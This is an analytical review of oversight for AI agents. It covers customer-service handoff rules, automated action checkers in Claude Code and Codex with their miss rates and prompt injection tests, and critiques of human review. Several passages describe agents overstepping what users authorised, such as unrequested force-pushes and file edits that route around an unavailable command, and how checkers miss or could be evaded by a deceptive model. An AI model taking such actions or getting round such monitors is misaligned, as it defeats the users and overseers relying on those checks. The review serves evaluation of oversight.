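Here M(t) is the record so far, r is the model's routing signal, a is the action the model chose, and s is the topic. F is fixed code that updates counts of clarifying questions and requests for a person. The model can propose a handoff at any point, but the rules determine whether the conversation qualifies for one. They also limit how many clarifying questions the agent can ask.

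This prevents a single ambiguous word from sending someone to staff, but if the company sets the threshold above one request, a customer who clearly asks for staff has to ask again. The counts also reset when the topic changes, so a customer whose problem looks like two different topics could have to start over. Wu and colleagues treat the thresholds as configuration settings and don't report them.

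More rules wouldn't necessarily help. Wu and colleagues criticise older systems in which a matching rule triggers an answer directly, because those systems react too readily to unreliable account data. In their own design, the model usually treats a matching rule as one more piece of evidence.

After launch, reviewers judged 1,508 conversations handled by the new system and 1,508 handled by an older one that searched help articles and wrote an answer. They rated 89.52 percent of the new system's conversations as accurate, against 79.00 percent of the old one's, or about 158 failures instead of 317. Customers had reached the two systems by different routes, so the new one may have had easier questions. The comparison is encouraging about the system as a whole, but it provides very little evidence about whether the handoff rules work, because the researchers didn't score handoff decisions separately.

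### A bank's agent for fraud reports

NatWest, a British bank, has built an agent whose only job is to find the right team for customers who report a suspicious payment. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent questions customers and classifies each case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive. Broadly, fraud is a payment the customer didn't make, a scam is one a criminal tricked them into making, and a dispute is a disagreement with a seller. Each needs different specialists, and the bank's existing phone menus and manual sorting often send people to the wrong ones.

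A second language model checks for conversations that should leave the automated chat. If a customer wants to stop or shows signs of being vulnerable, for example, it directs them to a more suitable route, such as a phone line to a specialist team. NatWest's researchers use a model for this decision, whereas Wu and colleagues use code, but they still defined the situations in advance and used a separate component from the one conducting the interview. Other filters block abusive messages, attempts to manipulate the agent and anything not in English. A customer who can't write in English may particularly need a person, so the language filter should hand them to staff as well as block the message.

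Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall above 90 percent for handoffs. Precision is the share of handoffs that were necessary. Recall is the share of conversations needing a handoff that got one. At 90 percent recall, one in ten customers who need a person stays with the agent.

The precision figure could be much lower in ordinary use. If a test contains equal numbers of customers who do and don't need a person, and the system classifies 90 percent of each group correctly, its precision is 90 percent. If the same system then handles 1,000 customers of whom only 20 need a person, it correctly passes on 18 of them but also passes on 98 of the other 980, so only about 16 percent of its handoffs are necessary. Atreya and colleagues don't report the mix in their test, so precision in ordinary use could be anywhere between these two figures, or higher.

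Another limitation is that handoffs were measured with a set of trigger phrases. A frightened customer may not use any of them, and someone coached by a scammer may hide what is going on.

To test the classification, the researchers had language models play about 3,000 customers, using transcripts of real phone calls and transaction records, so they could try many situations without risking anyone's money. Depending on the model, accuracy was 20.0 to 30.6 percent better than with the bank's older phone menu system. When the bank's experts played the customers, the improvement was 16.0 percent. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the smaller improvement with the experts is a reason to be careful with the simulated results.

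An automated judge also rated the conversations. It agreed with human raters 79 to 92 percent of the time on matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60 percent of the time on empathy and frustration. Random guessing would have agreed 50 percent of the time, since the ratings were yes-or-no. The judge did worst on qualities closely related to distress, which is one of the main reasons to bring in a person. Atreya and colleagues describe the agent as deployed but report no results from live customers.

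### Klarna from 2024 to 2026

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has much more experience with live customers. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. OpenAI repeated the claim that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched them on customer satisfaction. The announcement (in FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*) also claimed that repeat enquiries fell by 25 percent and that customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million.

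Klarna's assistant was already handing customers to staff in 2024. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried it that year, found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. He described it as basically a filter in front of customer support, according to Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost-cutting in customer service had gone too far (Bloomberg, *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People*, 2025). He blamed an excessive focus on cost for "lower quality" and said it was critical to tell customers that "there will be always a human if you want". The change was small at first, though many headlines treated it as a retreat from AI. Ivanova reported that a pilot had two freelance support workers, and a Klarna spokesperson told her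 the company was "very much still AI-first".

By November 2025, Siemiatkowski was saying that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, but the number of active users grew by 32 percent, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. Neither the total cost nor the cost per user shows what Klarna would have spent without the assistant.

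The quality claims are harder to reconcile. Klarna said satisfaction hadn't dropped after the launch, although its chief executive had complained of lower quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and poor help with complicated questions. Both accounts could be true if most people ask simple questions and like the quick answers, because their ratings can hide a smaller group with serious problems. Equal satisfaction scores for the assistant and staff may also make the assistant look better than it is, because staff receive the harder cases and angrier customers.

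In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said again that Klarna had focused too much on cost, and that "everyone who wants a human connection should get it". Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, reported that the company was recruiting enthusiastic customers to work part-time in support. Siemiatkowski said satisfaction scores were "through the roof". He expected Klarna's workforce to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

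In 2025, ITPro quoted him calling human customer service "a VIP thing", which shows some tension in his plans. He may mean that everyone can reach a well-trained person, which is the division of labour that supporters of handoff want. But if only favoured customers can, the others have no person to turn to when the agent is wrong.

Klarna's experience is good evidence that an agent can handle a large share of real customer service, and that a company can still regret how it used one. It is weak evidence about handoffs to staff, because Klarna has an interest in looking efficient and its public figures don't include how often the assistant was wrong or how many customers needed a person and never got one.

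### What customers say they want

Siemiatkowski's promise that anyone who asks can reach a person would be popular. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March. Half said that generative AI makes their dealings with companies easier, but 87 percent said it was essential that companies using it also offer a human agent. People who were unwilling to use AI support most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds.

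These answers don't measure how often people would use the option. Many may want it only as a backup, in which case offering it would add little work for staff. Gartner advises companies not to require customers to start with AI for every problem, and to let it attempt a solution only when its confidence is high. It warns that customers who have to go through several failed AI conversations before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again.

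An earlier Gartner release on the same survey (2026) reported that use of companies' own chatbots has not changed significantly since 2022. In a separate survey of senior leaders in several industries, only 24 percent of those in charge of customer service could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI. Gartner, which sells advice to these leaders, attributes the disappointing returns to a mismatch with customers' expectations. The surveys suggest this explanation but can't prove it.

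### Measuring whether the agent solved the problem

Companies often judge a support agent by its containment rate, the share of cases it closes without staff, which is easy to collect and appears to show how much work the agent has saved. The rate counts a case as a success whether the customer got the right refund, got the wrong one or gave up. A company can also raise it quickly by hiding the button customers use to reach a person.

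An agent's containment rate, the share of cases it closes without staff, can be misleading even for a company that only cares about cost. Suppose two agents each receive 1,000 cases. The first closes 900 without staff, but 150 of those customers come back to a person with the same problem. The second closes 800, and 20 come back. The first has the higher containment rate, 90 percent against 80, but it leaves staff with 250 cases rather than 220. CX Today similarly warns that a team which rewards quick closures may discourage the agent from escalating when it should.

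Repeat contact is a better measure, and Klarna deserves some credit for publishing a figure for it in 2024. The shop could count how many customers return with the same problem within, say, 30 days. But this would miss customers who give up, as well as those who receive £40 too much and don't report it.

To find those cases, the shop has to take a random sample of conversations that the agent closed alone and have staff check the outcome, as well as what the agent wrote, against the order and the policy. In the test that Wu and colleagues ran before launch, one customer's message was "Unfreeze my withdrawal", and the correct response was a help article about withdrawal restrictions. That may have been the best available reply, but the money was still frozen when the customer read it.

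Handoffs need their own measures:

- the share of customers who asked for a person and reached one, and how long they waited
- the share of handoffs in which the customer had to repeat information
- how often the receiving team had to transfer the case again
- the share of cases in the random sample that should have gone to staff but didn't

Satisfaction scores are still useful if the shop reports them separately for routine questions, disputes and customers who left before the end. The rating from the woman with the cracked kettle would barely change the overall average, but it would change the average for late returns much more.

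## The case for replacing most approvals with automated checks

Handoff relies on the agent to recognize when it can't handle a task, and approval gates rely on a person to read every request. Supporters of automated checkers hope to avoid relying on either by putting a second program between the agent and its tools.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues for replacing most approvals with automated checks in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company concluded that many users were approving by reflex.

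A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most commands are safe and should be approved. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they can be critical, although someone may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Anthropic's figures on how people avoid the prompts are more persuasive. About 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For those users, the realistic alternative to an automated checker is no check. A checker also doesn't get tired, and in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it stopped far more planted dangerous commands than the testers did.

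### How auto mode decides

In Anthropic's system, called auto mode, fixed rules sort the agent's actions before a model checks any of them. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, usually run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one that allows a particular test command. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as permission to run any command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the model's check.

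Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, except for edits to a list of protected files. Anthropic allows this because it is faster and because programmers normally keep their projects under version control, which records each change and lets them reverse it.

Almost everything else goes to an automated checker, a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier. It checks most terminal commands, web requests, uses of outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. In the first of two stages, the classifier answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the material and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage adds little time or computation overall.

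The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. If it read the explanations, it might approve a deletion because the agent claimed the user had already agreed to it. Anthropic leaves out tool results because they can contain prompt injection. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if anything looks suspicious.

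Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and results made the classifier do worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overreached. With only the actions as input, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

A checker that can't see tool results will miss some mistakes. On the shop's support agent, a similar checker wouldn't see that the search had returned two kettle orders, so it couldn't detect that the agent had picked the wrong one. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out tool results protects against hostile content. It has since restored some of the missing information. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project runs, for example, Claude Code now checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

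When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task without working around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval requests again. Approving the action switches auto mode back on. Users can also review recent refusals and allow a retry.

If nobody was present to ask, the March version ended the run at that limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now continues without the blocked action. In both versions, only refusals count towards the limit, so a dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows does not help trigger human review.

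### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature in April 2026 for Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that approval prompts can make users less safe. People who tire of them may remove every restriction, approve commands they don't understand, or write rules that allow far too much. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", a programming language in which an agent can do almost anything.

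Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't reach the network. Only actions outside these limits need approval, and Auto-review gives that decision to a second Codex agent. OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent's job is to finish the task, so it may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode, but Auto-review approved 713 and refused only seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The researchers estimate that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

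| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without a model's check | Reading, searching and most edits to project files | Actions the sandbox already allows |
| What the checker reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results |
| What happens on refusal | The agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way | The agent gets a reason, and finds a safer way or asks the user |
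| What stops the agent | Three refusals in a row or 20 in a session | Three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. A similar checker in the shop could have seen both kettle orders, but the agent's own account of events could also have misled it, a risk Anthropic chose to avoid.

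Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of invented cases of overreach and approved 99.1 percent of real requests that users had approved. OpenAI cites the second figure to show that the feature doesn't get in users' way, and it is good evidence of that. It isn't evidence that the approved actions were safe, because the case for Auto-review is based on the assumption that users approve too easily.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But the checkers explain only part of the difference, since just 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with no checker at all. The OpenAI results are better evidence that a checker helps, because the success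 rate was 19.03 percent without Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

### The March error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions before describing it publicly.

| Actions | What the figure measures | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Acceptable actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
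| 52 real actions in which the agent overreached | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by reducing the needless refusals a programmer's agent runs into from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 acceptable actions. But it also raises the share of real overreaching actions that get through from 6.6 percent to 17 percent.

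Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The sample also leaves out any overreach that escaped notice, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. If the classifier tends to overlook the same things as people do, its real miss rate is higher than 17 percent.

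In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes submitted for review), and Claude then tries a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but allows it because the user asked for a clean-up. An earlier approval of a similar action can cause the same error. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

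Whether a 17 percent miss rate is acceptable depends on how the user handled approvals before auto mode. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned the checks off but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully read every request.

### Later changes and a wider default

The consent rules are now more explicit. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, stay blocked whatever the user has said. The classifier also enforces limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It finds them by rereading the conversation, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a fixed rule.

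Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks over two weeks and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of the ones it had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 percent to 7 percent.

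The improvement on unseen attacks is encouraging, since Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to them. But Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against reading 7 percent as the miss rate in ordinary use. The August results include no new figure for real overreaching actions, so they don't show how much the new consent rules have reduced the most common kind of miss.

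According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began as an optional preview on Claude's Team plan. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also be the default in most other Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in an edition checked against the software on November 12, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Sessions specially configured for health data still start with manual approval.

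Willison (2026), an independent software developer, responds to the August announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agrees that an automated checker is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. He asks for more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection, and would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm in the first place.

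Some of the evidence from customers is weaker than it looks. At Gusto, a company that sells software to small businesses, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May had included a refusal. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, treats this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one refusal. The figure would be stronger evidence if Gusto had reported how many of the refused actions were dangerous.

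### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For severity, 0 was a reversible change on the user's own computer, 7 was something like deleting rows from a company's live database, and 10 was irreversible damage to a whole company.

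Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The share was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is more relevant than a test with planted commands because it measures real harm. But the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and users have good reasons to choose manual approval for dangerous work. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if the reviewers are careful, because those sessions include more of the dangerous work.

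The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how the flagging works. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 24 in each did serious harm. If the safety software flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

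The grading adds more uncertainty because a model had to judge what each user had asked for, which is the kind of judgement the classifier most often gets wrong. Anthropic, which sells the product, also chose the measure and published the result.

Some of the possible bias is in the other direction. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so an auto mode session may contain more actions and more chances to do damage. The manual group may also include people who saw few prompts because they had written broad rules. If so, the comparison is partly between auto mode and no review.

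The result fits Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer than the way most people use approval prompts, but it doesn't show how much of the difference auto mode caused. Anthropic could measure this by randomly assigning new users a starting mode and comparing the rates of serious harm per thousand sessions.

### Why an independent test found 81 percent missed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stored files. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, varied how specifically each request was worded, how many items it could cover and how much damage a mistake would do. One request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in a simulated system that also contained jobs the agent had no permission to cancel.

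The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, or 81 percent.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Allowed anyway | Authorised | Blocked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it did not review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

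Part of the gap between 81 percent and Anthropic's 17 percent comes from file edits. When the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items. That file was inside the project, so auto mode allowed the edit without a check. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to get around the classifier. Anthropic reasons that programmers can reverse project edits. This works well for source code, but less well for a file that controls a running system, because the edit may do damage before anyone looks.

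Tasks that involved deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. The miss rate across the other three task types was 64 percent.

Even among the actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70 percent of the unauthorised ones, mainly because the test was much harder than ordinary work. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary sessions in which someone or something had noticed the problem, so they probably included more obvious overreach. Ji and colleagues say that the two figures aren't directly comparable and that theirs doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

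In the test, the classifier was more likely to stop a command aimed at many items than a precise command aimed at one wrong item, although the mix of tasks explains some of that difference. To detect that a single job belongs to somebody else, the classifier would need the list of jobs and their owners, which is in the tool results that Anthropic leaves out of its input.

With auto mode on, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 when it ran without permission checks. This small gain could be chance, since each request was run only once. The study used one agent model, a simulated system and the April 2026 version of auto mode, so it can't establish the current product's error rate. A Claude model judged the actions, though a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The study is most useful as evidence that a low miss rate in everyday programming may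 not carry over to work where the limits of the user's permission are unclear.

### Shared blind spots

Both companies have one of their own models check another. If the agent and the checker learned from similar data, they may make similar mistakes. For example, if the agent takes "clean up old branches" to include colleagues' branches, the checker might interpret the request the same way.

Automated checking depends on the checker not missing too many of the agent's mistakes. If an agent overreaches once in 1,000 actions and the checker misses 17 percent of such cases, one overreach gets through in about 5,900 actions. But if the checker misses mostly the mistakes that the agent is inclined to make, invented test cases will make it look better than it is. Anthropic's 52 real cases are therefore better evidence of the problem than its 1,000 invented ones, despite the small sample.

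Anthropic's closest reply is to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier. The classifier then has to judge the action itself, so it may stop a harmful action even if the agent has concealed its reasons. This is a good answer to the worry that an agent could persuade the classifier to allow a harmful action, but not to the worry that both would misread the same request.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. They recommend other kinds of monitoring alongside it.

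Using a checker from another company might reduce shared mistakes, but it wouldn't give the checker facts it lacks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project's files define what the command does. Whoever trained it, a checker that reads only the command can't tell which files will be deleted.

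Their alternative first runs each command in a sealed-off environment, records what it changed, and then uses a model to check whether the changes fit the user's request. If they don't, the system restores the earlier state. In 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking command would destroy a file, harm occurred in 7.8 percent of cases with this system and in 35.3 to 94.1 percent with six existing ones. The new system blocked only 1 percent of matching tasks in which the command was harmless.

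The researchers built both the system and this set of tasks, which favours an approach that observes what commands do. One of the six existing systems was auto mode, but it used a different company's model as its classifier, so the results don't measure the error rate of Anthropic's product. The method also can't undo effects outside the sealed-off environment, such as a payment, so it blocks network access during the trial run.

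For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. They can switch to manual approval for a whole session or write a rule that always requires it for a particular type of command. Vorwerck describes engineers who already work this way. One at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own code but reads each of Claude's comments on colleagues' work before it goes out. At Garner Health, a manager has set auto mode not to approve messages or emails to other people. These users know in advance which work is sensitive, but someone who asks for a routine clean-up without realising that it could reach a live system has no reason to switch to manual approval.

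## The case that a reviewer's presence is not oversight

Approval gates, handoff and automated checkers all leave some decisions to a person, and much of their appeal depends on that person doing the job well. In the AMIE simulation, independent raters thought the reviewing physicians made the right decision in only half the cases. Some critics argue that adding a reviewer can make matters worse, because an organisation may trust a bad system more, blame the reviewer when the system fails, and wear down the skills that review depends on.

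### Policies that assume people can do the job

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, proposals, court rulings, manuals and guidance documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that staff can overrule the machine, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. These documents rarely cite evidence that people can provide this oversight. When they do cite research, it is usually to warn that people rely too much on a computer's advice.

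Green first argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. Besides laboratory experiments, he cites officials' use of such tools at work. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges, by contrast, often overruled software that assessed defendants' risk, frequently to detain people it had recommended for release. In several studies, they were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. So overruling the software often doesn't necessarily make someone a good reviewer.

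Green's second claim is that the promise of human oversight helps flawed tools get adopted. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and must be good enough to justify the change if it does. If the court didn't trust COMPAS, telling judges to be careful didn't improve the program.

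The evidence for the first claim is substantial, though Green reports an exception. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores families for risk. Risk scores are also unusually hard to check, since a judge can't look up whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. Refund claims are easier to check because an employee can look up how many kettles the shop sent a customer. Green's evidence may therefore understate how well refund reviewers do, at least when the screen shows them the right records.

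His second claim is harder to establish. Green shows that courts, agencies and software companies defend their tools by pointing to the person in charge, but he doesn't compare them with similar organisations that couldn't use that defence. Some might have adopted the same tools without it.

### Blame for the nearest person

Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the leaders who chose the system and the companies that sold it are mainly to blame.

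*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

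The pilots made a basic mistake, and Elish doesn't deny it, but she complains that American news reports concentrated on them and left the sensors until later in the story. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this plane. The computer controlled most of a typical flight, while American regulations made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for all of it.

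An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode switched off the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber probably wasn't at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver may have been watching a video at the time, so she was not blameless. But Uber had asked her to monitor a system that mostly worked and to take over at a moment's notice, which people are known to do badly.

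Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and both the press and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer's product. The technicians couldn't have known about the overdoses, because the machine displayed that the dose hadn't been delivered. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident becomes public immediately and the operator had at least some information to act on.

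An approval gate fits that description well. In the kettle case, the employee had some information about the refund and the log records who approved it, but the agent made the real mistake several steps earlier. Elish studied a few famous accidents, mostly through American news coverage, so her work can't show how often this happens, but it explains why a record of who approved an action is a poor guide to who could have prevented it.

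### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, offers an explanation for why people do so badly when they are left to watch a machine. She observed that designers may automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave those same operators to do whatever couldn't be automated. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

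Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. A takeover also tends to happen when something has already gone wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary work. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, which someone responding to an alarm has no time to do.

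Bainbridge also cites research that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge says the operator has "an impossible task" in judging which of those decisions to reject.

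She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, since their operators get the least practice. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, if managers found that laughable, practice on a simulator. She also worried that the next generation of operators would never have run a plant by hand, as the first people to watch automated plants had.

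Some of this doesn't apply to a support agent, because a shop can put a refund on hold for an hour, while the crew of a falling aircraft can't wait. Her point about knowledge does apply. An employee who has handled hundreds of complaints may know to check for a second order, which someone hired only to approve the agent's proposals may never learn to do.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent look for evidence and consider alternatives less often, so they get worse at both. Beginners may not develop these abilities at all. Reviewers then fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting an answer because it is well written or has citations.

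The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will produce agents that write more confident, skimmable summaries, even if nobody intends it. Reviewers can then approve those summaries more easily without thinking.

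The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show it happening in any actual agent. Much of their evidence on skills comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and from programmers' accounts of their own boredom. Checking an agent's work may have different effects from having it do the work, since a reviewer who keeps finding mistakes is at least practising how to find them. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

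### Doctors with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test of skill loss. The doctor inspects the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths on the screen, and researchers can easily turn the software off to see how well the doctor does alone. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

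The best-known result, published in 2025, comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Researchers compared examinations that experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cites this as evidence that relying on AI can harm performance, but warns that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

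Given the sample sizes, the real difference could be anywhere from about two to ten percentage points. The doctors may not have caused all of it, because the study didn't randomly assign them to use AI or work without it. Changes in the patients, the workload or other conditions at the centres could have contributed. After the centres introduced the software, they did only some examinations without it, and those patients may have differed from the earlier ones.

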